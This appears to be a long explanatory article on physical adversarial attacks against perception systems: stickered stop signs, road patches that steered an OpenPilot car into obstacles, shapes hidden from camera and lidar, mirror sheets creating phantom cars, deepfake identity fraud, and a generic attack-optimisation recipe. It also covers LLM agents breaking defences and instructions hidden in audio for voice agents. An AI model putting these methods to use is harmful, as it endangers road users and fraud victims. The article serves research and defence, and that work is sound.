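A phone makes one decision when it checks a face, but a car's software makes new decisions many times a second. Each decision changes what the camera sees next, so one mistake by a model can fade or grow before it affects anything on the road. Researchers have traced the effects of errors further in vehicles than in baggage scanners or face locks, in some experiments as far as a collision.

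### From one frame to a steering command

A typical automated car runs a loop, often about 20 times a second. A detector finds objects in each camera frame. A tracker links detections across successive frames and estimates each object's position and speed. A planner chooses a path, and a controller turns it into steering and braking. The car moves, and the camera takes the next frame.

The tracker largely determines how much a single wrong frame matters. Many trackers start following an object after the detector finds it in H consecutive frames, and drop it after the detector misses it in R consecutive frames. In the first tests by Wang and colleagues, the simulated car stopped at every altered stop sign. They also tried settings from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI, and from a research tracker. The last three columns below assume 20 frames a second, a speed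 of 30 mph, and an attack that gives the detector a 90% chance of missing the object in each frame, independently of the other frames.

| Tracker | H | R | Time until it drops an object | Distance travelled | Chance of missing R given frames in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoware.AI | 3 | 5 | 0.25 s | 3.4 m | 59% |
| Apollo | 4 | 6 | 0.3 s | 4 m | 53% |
| Research tracker | 4 | 40 | 2 s | 27 m | 1.5% |

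A large R therefore makes it hard to hide something the car has already detected. It also prolongs errors, because the car may keep reacting to a false object for R frames after the attack ends. Li and colleagues' survey of machines that act in the world lists an attack called Tracker Hijacking, which alters only a few frames and causes long tracking failures. For example, if the detector's box around a parked car drifts sideways for a few frames, the tracker may register it as pulling out and keep predicting that movement.

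*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking makes attacks on self-driving cars harder, but that carefully made adversarial examples still succeed.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known altered road sign comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), in which Eykholt and others put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a neural network would read it as a different sign of their choosing. The stickers worked in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. The network only classified signs and did not have to find them in a street scene.

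In the same month, Lu and colleagues published their doubts that printed signs could fool a moving car's detector. They then reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the stickered signs did not fool standard detectors. This is compatible with the signs fooling a classifier, because a detector has to find the sign as well as name it.

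Two months later, three of the four researchers who had said that detectors were not "currently" fooled published a successful attack. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported attacks that fooled two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO. Some of these attacks used physical objects, though those needed large perturbations. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported speed-limit signs, made without access to the recognition system's internals, that consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving.

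A moving camera therefore makes attacks harder but does not reliably prevent them. The dispute was about what the software recognised, not how the car then drove. According to Wang and colleagues, until 2023 researchers who hid road objects from detectors had measured only how often a detector missed the object.

### A dirty patch on the road

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on lane centring, a driver-assistance feature that steers a car along the middle of its lane while the driver stays ready to take over. The attack targeted OpenPilot, an open-source system that owners can install in ordinary cars. OpenPilot's neural network finds the lane lines in the camera picture, and other software steers along a path between them.

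A single misread frame has almost no effect on such a system. The controller can turn the steering by at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second, or 1.25° before the next frame arrives. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by about 0.3 millimetres. The attack therefore has to work on many consecutive frames, even as the car's response changes the camera's view, for example by drifting left so that the camera sees the patch from further left.

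Expectation over transformation averages over random views, so it does not account for how the car's response to an attack changes what its camera sees next. Sato and colleagues instead used a model of the car's motion to predict where it would be after responding to the attack so far. They generated the next camera picture from that position and adjusted the patch to bend the detected lane lines further.

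The patch imitates a dirty road repair. Its pattern is grey and darker than the lane markings, and it leaves them visible, so a person can still see where the lane runs.

Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time to a hazard. They added patches digitally to 40 recorded drives and attacked each drive once to the left and once to the right. Even the faintest patches succeeded in 97.5% of cases, after 0.9 seconds on average. With a patch of medium visibility, they compared their method with two simpler ones over the same area of road:

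| Length of patch | Motion model | Expectation over transformation on one frame | Painting a false lane line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

The patches are 5.4 metres wide, enough to cover a standard 3.6-metre highway lane, and the most successful ones are as long as three buses. Sato and colleagues suggest that attackers could pose as road workers and lay the patch in pieces.

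In a driving simulator, researchers tried to make a car hit a concrete barrier on a highway and an oncoming truck on a local road. They ran the test ten times from each of 18 starting positions, and the car crashed every time, although the patch in these tests was 70 metres long.

The simulator left out features such as automatic emergency braking, so Sato and colleagues also used a Toyota Camry fitted with OpenPilot. As the car drove at about 28 mph past cardboard boxes just outside its lane, they fed its software the lane-detection errors recorded in the simulator, rather than laying a patch on the road. The Camry hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The emergency braking never triggered, and the collision warning sounded in five runs, on average less than half a second before impact.

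The evidence that a printed patch causes those errors comes from a 1:12 paper model of a road. With the patch, the software output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the attackers' target of 23.4°, compared with 0.9° to the right without it. It did so under 12 lighting conditions. Each step from patch to collision therefore has some physical evidence, but nobody drove a real car over a real patch. The attackers also knew the software's internals. Patches built for one version of OpenPilot's network worked on others 63% of the time on average, and Sato and colleagues could not test other makers' systems.

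### An object that camera and lidar both miss

Many self-driving cars combine data from a camera and lidar, a technique called fusion. Stickers barely affect lidar, so fusion seems to offer protection as long as at least one sensor is right.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked a vehicle's camera and lidar together by changing an object's shape, which affects both sensors. They took a 3D model of a traffic cone, a bench or a toy car and moved points on its surface by small amounts until neither the camera's detector nor the lidar's detector reported it. The main technical difficulty was that the lidar software groups laser points into small cells before its neural network processes them. The yes-or-no test of whether a point falls inside a cell gives no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation.

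They tested the objects in 100 recorded driving scenes against combinations of detectors from Apollo and Autoware.AI, whose internals they knew. They counted a success only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining the two results could have recovered it. Both detectors missed the altered cones and benches every time and the toy cars at least 91% of the time. The alterations moved points on the surface by about 3 centimetres on average. Random dents of similar size worked in only 8% of scenes, so the damage alone does not explain the result.

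The physical tests were smaller. Cao and colleagues drove a car with a lidar around a 75-centimetre printed cube. The lidar detector found the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box of the same size. To test both sensors together, they used a cone and road at about one-seventh scale. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system found the ordinary cone at 19.

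In a simulator, a car controlled by Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one in all 100. Neither detector picked up the altered cone in any frame, so the tracker had no earlier detections to use. Hitting a light plastic cone is not serious, but an attacker could fill it with stone or metal.

The result applies to fusion by fixed rules, in which each sensor has its own detector. Cao and colleagues did not test systems in which one neural network combines the data from both sensors, or a complete self-driving car. They suggest adding radar or more cameras and lidars at different positions, though an object's shape affects radar too. The attack still succeeded 66% of the time against the best defence they tried, which was smoothing the sensor data.

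### A car detected in an empty space

Lidar detectors can also report objects that are not there. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible but Detected*, laid flat mirror sheets on the road. A mirror reflects the laser pulses away from the sensor, which leaves a gap in the point cloud. Real cars also leave gaps, because they block the pulses from reaching the road behind them, so the detectors reported a car.

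The training data probably explain much of this. In KITTI, a public set of labelled driving scenes, the researchers found that 332 of the 28,242 boxes marked "car" contained no lidar points and about a tenth contained ten or fewer. The labellers could also see camera images, so they marked cars that the lidar had missed. A detector trained on these labels learns that a car can be present where there are hardly any points.

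Kobayashi and colleagues modelled the gap as a trapezium and searched for the size that most often caused a false car detection. In simulation the attack worked every time between 11 and 21 metres. With real mirror sheets, one detector falsely detected a car 100% of the time at 10 metres and 98% at 15 metres, and another 98% of the time at 10 metres. The sheets are cheap and lie flat, and the attacker need not be present.

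A person looking at the same lidar data would see a hole in the road, not a car, so better training could help. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that detectors trained on less strictly labelled data may be less susceptible. They propose a defence, BB-Validator, which stopped every attack while keeping detection accuracy high, though an adaptive attack would be a harder test.

The attack aims to make a car brake unnecessarily. The reported rates are for the lidar detector alone. In a car that also uses a camera, the outcome would depend on which sensor the software relied on.

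### Designing the stop sign around the car

The road patch and the altered cone led to collisions in simulation. But in the first simulations with altered stop signs, the car always stopped, even though some of the attacks often fooled detectors. Wang and colleagues found two reasons why the car still stopped.

Earlier attackers prepared for the wrong mix of views because they gave all apparent sizes of a road sign equal weight. A sign of width L at distance D has size s = L·f/D in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. A car approaching at steady speed covers the same distance between frames, so the number of frames in which the sign appears at each size is proportional to 1/s². When the sign looks twice as large, it appears in only a quarter as many frames per pixel of growth.

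They had also spent effort on views that could not matter. Once the car is closer than its braking distance, it is too late to stop, and beyond the detector's range there is nothing to hide. Wang and colleagues weighted the sizes by 1/s² and kept only the range in between. Each change alone raised the rate of violations by 20 to 28 percentage points on average, while the two together raised it by about 70. The redesigned signs made the simulated car run the stop line in these shares of ten runs:

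| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v2 | 100% | left out | left out |
| YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | left out |
| YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The researchers left out speeds at which the car sometimes failed to stop even for an unaltered sign. The attack is weakest at low speed. A slow car can stop in a short distance, so the sign has to stay hidden until the car is close, when the sign is large in the picture and hard to hide.

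Whether an attack made the car run a sign also depended on the settings of the rest of the car. At 35 mph, a car braking gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, needs about 36 metres to stop, and one braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 20. The older attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign in 96% of frames at 30 to 35 metres but in only 12% at 20 to 25. With the Autoware.AI tracker, it caused violations in half the runs with gentle braking and in none with hard braking. The earlier finding that no published attack made the car run a sign therefore applies to one configuration, not to cars in general.

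In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors caused collisions with pedestrians in 47% of runs, and in 82% after it was redesigned. They give no rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so weak detectors may have caused some of those collisions. All these attackers knew the detector's internals.

### Cars on sale

Commercial cars are harder to attack because the attacker doesn't know what model they use. When Wang and colleagues tested four popular cars, only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack worked. They had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had published the code, but their versions did about as well as the originals, or better, against known detectors, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the failures.

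The memory for signs that three of the four cars had is a better one. To measure it, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Against a car with this memory, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at about

N = d / (v · t)

successive moments, where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to see the sign before remembering it.

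This formula also shows a weakness in the test, which Wang and colleagues ran at 5 mph for safety. If d is 50 metres and t is one second, N is about 22 at that speed but 3.7 at 30 mph. An attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would then hide the sign on 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. Some of the attacks that failed in the car park might therefore do better in traffic.

The cars' other sensors and maps probably contributed little, because no map includes a temporary sign on a car park roof and the makers' manuals mention only cameras.

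Wang and colleagues can only guess why one car was easier to fool than academic detectors. The maker may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, which would make it more likely to ignore a doubtful sign, or the car may still use an older detection model because cars take years to develop. Neither successful attack worked on speed-limit signs in the same car.

An attack succeeded in these tests if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. The whole recognition feature failed in those cases, but a driver watching the road would still see the sign. The tests do not show how a car that brakes for signs by itself would respond.

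The tests on the four cars also covered only hidden signs, but phantom signs are easier to plant when a car remembers the signs it detects. Wang and colleagues printed signs using one published method, measured how often they fooled detectors outdoors, and calculated the effect on a car with such memory. If the attacker knows the detector, hiding a sign would succeed 45% of the time and planting a phantom sign would succeed 88% of the time. If the attacker doesn't know the detector, the figures are 12% and 64%. By this calculation, phantom signs are the greater threat.

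### Robots that turn pictures into movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs a robot's movements. It usually has no separate tracker or planner that could discard a brief error. The robot takes a new image after each movement and may correct itself, but an altered object stays in view throughout the task.

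*Tex3D* provides the strongest evidence from physical tests. Robots failed about two thirds of their tasks when the object they had to handle had an adversarial texture. Such failures are not necessarily dangerous, since missing a cup also counts as a failure.

Li and colleagues point out that an attack on a shared image encoder could affect every machine built on it. Many robots and language models use the same few encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, to convert a picture into the features that the rest of the model uses. The survey lists a 2025 attack on CLIP, AnyAttack, but classes it as digital, meaning that it alters image files rather than objects in front of a robot.

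## Attacks outside the laboratory, and what the law requires

Researchers carried out all the attacks on cars, scanners and voice assistants described so far. Criminals attack some of the same kinds of system, especially face recognition, but with much cruder methods.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near-harm involving AI, and found no evidence that any incident stemmed from an adversarial example. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) reached the same view and called the absence of documented cases "striking", given that more than 7,700 works on adversarial images had by then cited the 2013 paper that introduced the term. The 2023 result is somewhat dated because the database has kept growing, to 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026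 according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

### Masks, wigs and blinking photographs

The largest documented wave of attacks on face recognition hit ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies. It found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). People wore masks, showed pictures or videos of somebody else, or used deepfakes (AI-generated likenesses of real people) to claim unemployment benefits from the US government during the pandemic. The count includes only attempts that the company noticed, so it is a poor guide to how many succeeded. Some fraud did succeed. Federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man got fake driver's licences past ID.me while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5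 million scheme.

According to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police arrest 6 in crackdown on fraud syndicate*, police arrested six people in 2023 over loan applications made with eight stolen identity cards. Online lenders asked applicants for a live selfie, and the group used a face-swapping program to look like the people on the cards. It did this at least 20 times and got one loan, of HK$70,000. It also made 70 applications with the same cards but no AI-generated images, and got three loans. The numbers are too small for a firm comparison, but there is no sign that the deepfakes helped much.

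A case in the Indian city of Ahmedabad is more worrying because fake faces let a gang change victims' identity records. The records belonged to Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme, which banks use to confirm who a customer is. The gang took people's photographs from social media and used consumer AI services to turn them into short videos of the person blinking. It then played the videos on a screen to the kits that officials use for face verification, according to NDTV's *Gemini To Meta*. Once the kit accepted the video, the gang replaced the phone number on the victim's record with its own. It then received the victim's one-time passwords, which NDTV's *Interstate Gang Used Deepfakes To Commit Aadhaar Loan Fraud, Busted* says the victims never saw.

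Techlusive's *How AI deepfake scam used Aadhaar to take loans without victims knowing* (2026) reports modest sums, with loans of 25,000 to 50,000 rupees each (a few hundred US dollars) and takings of perhaps 1 to 1.5 million rupees a year. It also says that some kit operators and internet café agents helped to change the records in return for a commission. Anyone standing beside the kit would have seen a screen in front of the camera, however convincing the image on it, and paying that person removed this obstacle.

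None of these was an adversarial example in the sense that the altered turtle or the altered song was. The Hong Kong and Ahmedabad images showed the victims' faces, and the software correctly recognised them. The check that a live person was in front of the camera failed, and a human looking at the same pictures might well have made the same mistake, as they might with a mask or a wig. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless list the ID.me cases under "evasion attacks", because their category includes deliberate attempts to get past a model by simple means. A report that criminals already use evasion attacks may therefore refer to these simpler methods rather than to adversarial examples.

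Criminals have made far more money with cloned voices, but in the best-known recent case the voices deceived employees rather than voice recognition systems. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*, a US indictment unsealed on 5 November 2026 accuses three men of stealing about $129 million from businesses between July 2024 and February 2026. They allegedly sent accounting staff a confidentiality agreement, then called them while imitating the chief executive's voice and sometimes face, and finally passed them to a supposed lawyer who confirmed the transfer. This was not an adversarial example either, because the fraud didn't require any model to make an error. In one attempt, an employee of a New York investment bank authorised a payment of $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it.

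### The cheapest route

The lack of optimised attacks has a simple explanation. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that an attacker wants a result and takes the easiest way to it. The group, which included Ian Goodfellow, who helped make adversarial examples famous, looked for a real product that an attacker could sensibly target only with a change too small to see, and could not find a compelling one.

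They then worked through the scenarios that other researchers had used to justify their work. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which works from every angle and in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Someone trying to pass as another person at a guarded door would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to printed glasses, because the glasses fool only the camera and the disguise also fools the guard. Realistic masks later unlocked phones in tests, which supports this point. Disguising a command to a voice assistant is worth the trouble only if someone who would become suspicious is listening, and if the device does not reveal the command by confirming it aloud.

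Real attackers in Gilmer's survey alter inputs, but rarely in subtle ways. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers want to see the fight and don't mind poor quality. Spammers draw their image advertisements from scratch.

Defences against small changes can also fail against crude ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then known for handwritten digit recognition by drawing a single line across each digit at a random angle. It took a median of six tries to make the model err, and the attack used no information about the model's internals.

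This argument is strongest against invisible changes to image files. Most physical attacks on signs, faces and baggage are visible anyway, so for them the only question is whether a simpler method would work as well. The fallen stop sign is a slightly unfair comparison, because a city crew will put it back up and a human driver who knows the junction may notice that it is gone, whereas a few stickers could stay for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny, but they consider this an advantage rather than a necessity.

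Apruzzese and colleagues studied what attackers do in practice, using a security company's data from a working deep-learning detector for phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords. They examined pages that the detector had been unsure about and had passed to human analysts. Their slides give about 9,000 such pages for July 2022 alone, while Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600. Most looked unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers picked out 100 on which attackers had evidently tried to evade the detector by cropping, masking or blurring images. A person would still read these pages as intended, so they count as adversarial examples, though the attackers made them by hand with decades-old tricks.

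The sample includes only pages that left the detector uncertain. A very effective optimised attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the analysts would never have seen the page.

The same researchers found that, of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a figure in dollars and none counted the attacker's working time. Most count queries instead. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the lower count may have taken more hours.

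Deployed systems also give an attacker little information. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter as having several layers, with the early ones partly meant to block anyone who sends a stream of test inputs. The filter's verdict draws on more than one layer and is delayed, which makes it hard for an attacker to learn from. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to software that looks for intruders in network traffic. An outsider can't see such a model's gradients or query it, and the paper concludes that resource-intensive defences against gradient-based attacks have little benefit there.

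### Replies to the sceptics

Goodfellow disagreed with part of the 2018 paper and said so in a section of his own. His co-authors had pointed out that an attacker can try ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, so a defence that makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs makes it less secure. Goodfellow replied that an error is much more useful to an attacker if it is easy to find, repeats reliably and carries over to other models than if it turns up by luck.

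He proposed to decide by how often attackers will be present. If a defence costs a points of accuracy on normal inputs and gains b points under attack, and a share p of inputs comes from attackers, the defence pays when

p · b > (1 − p) · a, or p > a / (a + b)

A defence that loses 4 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 36 on hostile ones is therefore worthwhile when more than 10% of inputs are hostile. In the paper's image-classification example, the threshold was 7.1%. Both figures are far above the share of travellers who carry a concealed knife, but the formula treats all errors as equally bad. At a checkpoint, missing a knife is much worse than searching someone needlessly, so the threshold is much lower.

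Defenders may also fail to notice attacks, and an incident database contains only what somebody recognised and reported. A car that misses an altered sign behaves like a car that misses an ordinary one, and a bag that gets through X-ray screening raises no suspicion if no human inspector views the images. On their last slide, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The reply is fair, but it is weak evidence on its own because it is consistent with any number of undetected attacks, including none. Fraudsters do get caught, as in Ahmedabad, where a businessman noticed that his passwords had stopped arriving, and the methods that are discovered are the simple ones.

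Evidence that criminals don't compute gradients doesn't quite show that they never optimise, because an attacker without gradients can still search for inputs that a particular model misreads. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would change a file at random, keep whatever worked best and repeat. The genetic algorithm that altered spoken commands worked in much the same way.

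The strongest reply is that attacks are becoming cheaper, because agents based on language models can now do part of the expert's work. In March 2025, the best agent in the benchmark by Carlini and colleagues broke 21% of the real defences, and attempts in those tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. In the version published that July, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% by itself, and several agents together broke 37%. In 2026 *Claudini* reported that AI agents had devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and it recommends this kind of automated attack as the minimum test for any new defence.

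The agents behind these figures could inspect what they attacked in both studies, which most criminals could not do. Even with that access, the age of the code mattered, and no agent in the March tests broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the programming library TensorFlow. Cheap expertise does not give attackers the software inside a car or an airport scanner, but it does help them attack products built on openly available models, which are more common than they were in 2018.

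Voice agents are the most likely setting for adversarial attacks to become worthwhile. An altered road sign affects one junction, but a recording is free to copy, and a single file on a popular site could reach every agent that processes it. The AudioHijack recordings, built on open models, also worked on commercial services that ran versions of those models. Gilmer's objection still partly applies. If no person listens to the file, a plain spoken instruction may work as well as a computed one, and models often obey plain instructions. An optimised sound is worth the effort only where a person would hear the plain instruction or a filter would catch it, so it becomes more attractive as such filters spread.

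### What the rules ask

EU legislators did not wait for a documented attack before addressing adversarial examples in the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, technical measures must address several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no maximum attack success rate or other pass mark.

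The article does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk uses listed by name in the Act were due to start on 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards before they have to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. This matters for adversarial inputs because "where appropriate" means little until a standard sets out which tests to run.

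Even then, the article will apply to few of the systems that researchers and criminals have attacked. The Act's list of high-risk uses, as adopted in 2024, excludes face checks whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as those the Hong Kong lenders used. Cars and airport security equipment come under separate EU rules, and Article 15 affects them only indirectly, because legislators must take its requirements into account when they revise those rules.

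The NIST taxonomy has no legal force at all. Vassilev and colleagues write that it is voluntary and creates neither a legal standard nor a legal defence, and they make no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable. It is useful chiefly for its bluntness about defences. It tells developers to test them against strong adaptive attacks and counts only three kinds as having held up so far:

- Adversarial training, the best of the defences tested against X-Adv. It is expensive and usually costs some accuracy on normal inputs.
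- Randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It also costs accuracy.
- Formal verification, which proves mathematically that the output cannot change within a given range of inputs. It needs a great deal of computation.

The robustness proof for smoothing covers only changes whose total size, summed over all the input values, stays below a limit. A metal object in a suitcase or a printed nose on a face changes the input by far more than that.

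## What the cases share and where they differ

In the table below, "harder conditions" are complications that a real attacker would probably face, such as an awkward position or an unfamiliar model.

| Case | Sensor | Attacker's knowledge | Best result | Under harder conditions | Product on sale tested? | Check behind the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solid objects | Colour camera | Full | Turtle labelled "rifle" in 82% of photographs | 0.2% for patches seen close up at a steep angle | No | Weight sensor, in some shops |
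| Speech files | None | Full | 1,000 of 1,000 chosen sentences | 6% to 8% of target words on some unfamiliar recognisers | Yes, but only to garble transcripts | None in the tests |
| Speech over the air | Microphone | Full | 97% to 100% for a phrase inserted in a parked car | 0 of 20 sentences with the loudspeaker hidden in a lecture room | No | Anyone in earshot |
| Voice assistants | Microphone | Outputs of a related service | 49 of 50 commands, in up to 30 plays | 1 of 10 commands at first try, with somebody talking | Yes | Wake word, user's confirmation |
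| Baggage | X-ray scanner | Full | Detection score cut from 91.35 to 33.16 | Cut only to 76.17 with random placement | Scanner yes, its software no | Human screener, except with alarm-only viewing |
| 3D faces | Projector and camera | Full | 95% dodging, simulated | 40% impersonation, ten people | Yes, but with other attacks | Liveness check, infrared image |
| Vehicles | Camera and lidar | Full | 100 collisions in 100 simulated runs | 2 of 30 combinations on cars on sale | Yes, four cars | Tracker, sign memory, driver |

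The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the cases. In most rows the two results also come from different attacks, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of one added difficulty. The baggage row is an exception, because the same printed objects produced both scores.

### One recipe for most sensors

Most of these attackers solved a version of the same problem:

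minimise over p: E_{v∼V} [ L( f( S_v(p) ), t ) ] + λ · c(p)

- p is whatever the attacker can make, such as a texture, a sound or the shape of a metal object.
- S_v is a simulated sensor under condition v, for example one camera angle, one room or one position of the head.
- f is the surrogate model, t the output the attacker wants, and L the loss.
- c(p) is a cost for changes that people would notice or that a printer could not make.

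Much of the ingenuity in these papers went into making the simulated sensor smooth enough for a gradient to pass back to p, as Cao and colleagues did for lidar and the X-Adv researchers did for X-rays. PhyTalker, an audio attack described in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), takes the same approach. It compensates for the distortion that devices and rooms add, and uses several surrogate models at once.

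Nothing in the formula makes f resemble the model inside a product, so transfer is the least reliable part of the method. To improve transfer in their attack on speech recognisers, Olivier and colleagues optimised against two surrogates together, kept the version that worked best on a third, and left dropout on, which switches off random parts of a network at each step. Without dropout, the attack on the surrogate became faster and stronger but no longer transferred. Averaging over the many slightly different networks that dropout produces seems to help for the same reason as averaging over many rooms.

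### Small changes that add up

The linear explanation, in which many tiny changes add up to a large one, is not specific to images. Five seconds of speech give a model 80,000 inputs, about half as many as a colour photograph of the usual size.

Goodfellow and colleagues supported this with their one-step attack on handwritten digits. The attack changed each pixel by at most a quarter of the brightness range, which left the digits readable. A deep network built from linear pieces misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. As they moved further in the attack's direction, the network's scores changed almost linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range.

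They also used linearity to explain transfer. If networks trained on one task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving the deep network's adversarial digits to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near learned reference points. When the linear classifier and the deep network both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the radial basis function network and the deep network, the figure was 54.3%. The difference fits the explanation, but they acknowledged that linearity doesn't account for every shared mistake.

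Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object to the linearity explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, because attacks that take many small steps work better than single-step attacks, which would not happen if the model were linear. Speech recognisers such as DeepSpeech fit the explanation even less well. Near-linearity is therefore at most part of the cause, though small changes to many inputs can still add up in a model that is not perfectly linear.

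### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many perturbations exploit real patterns in the training data. In their terms, a feature is any function g that turns an input x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · g(x) ] > 0

and robust if it stays useful under the worst perturbation the attacker may make:

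E[ min over δ of y · g(x + δ) ] > 0

Ordinary training rewards only accurate prediction, so a classifier will learn a pattern that predicts "cat" even if people can't see the pattern and a tiny change to the image can reverse it.

Their key experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They altered each training picture slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabeled the picture to match, so that an obvious picture of a dog might be labeled a cat. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained normally.

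That version used wrong labels picked at random. A stricter version gave every picture of a given class the same wrong label, so the features a person could see would lead the new classifier to mislabel real pictures. The classifier still scored 43.7%, so the perturbations must have carried information that classifiers use to recognize real cats and dogs.

This would also explain transfer, since models trained on similar data would pick up the same hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. Attacks built on another network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

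*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that sceptics who took part in a published exchange about the result ended up replicating and largely extending it. The false cars that lidar detectors detected above mirror sheets look like a physical example of the same effect, since the detectors had probably learned that pattern from their training data.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a serious objection to calling these patterns features of the world. They rebuilt pictures to contain only what an ordinary classifier responds to, then trained networks on them in four ways, three of which used no labels. In the worst of the four, the networks kept 31% of their normal accuracy, compared with 79% for pictures rebuilt from what an attack-resistant classifier responds to. The hidden patterns may therefore be shortcuts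 that are useful mainly for training with labels. Most classifiers would still be exposed, because most learn from labels.

### Newer evidence

Ilyas and colleagues conceded that other causes might exist, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated two of them in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They built perturbations that fooled one network but not others of the same design trained from different random starting points. Repeating the relabelling experiment with these perturbations gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, about as good as guessing, whereas ordinary perturbations gave 62.0% and 33.4%. The perturbations that fooled only one network evidently exploit its quirks and carry no shared pattern.

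The quirks were also fragile. After small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes, the attacked network went back to the correct label for about 86% of the pictures, whereas with ordinary perturbations it kept the wrong label 95% of the time. Quirks were common when the perturbation budget was tiny. The share of successful attacks that barely affected the other networks was 64% at 1/255 and only 0.2% at 8/255.

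A camera also shifts, crops and recolours what it records, and physical attackers use large perturbations. Attacks that survive a sensor therefore probably use shared patterns. That would be bad for defenders, because attacks that use shared patterns also transfer. Crawford and colleagues tested only image files, so this inference is a guess.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise from how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if few of them are active at once, but the features then overlap slightly. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features and so switch on one that should be off. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more overlap made the networks easier to attack, and training them on adversarial examples reduced the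 overlap. In a full-sized image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether such training reduces overlap, and had to measure the overlap indirectly.

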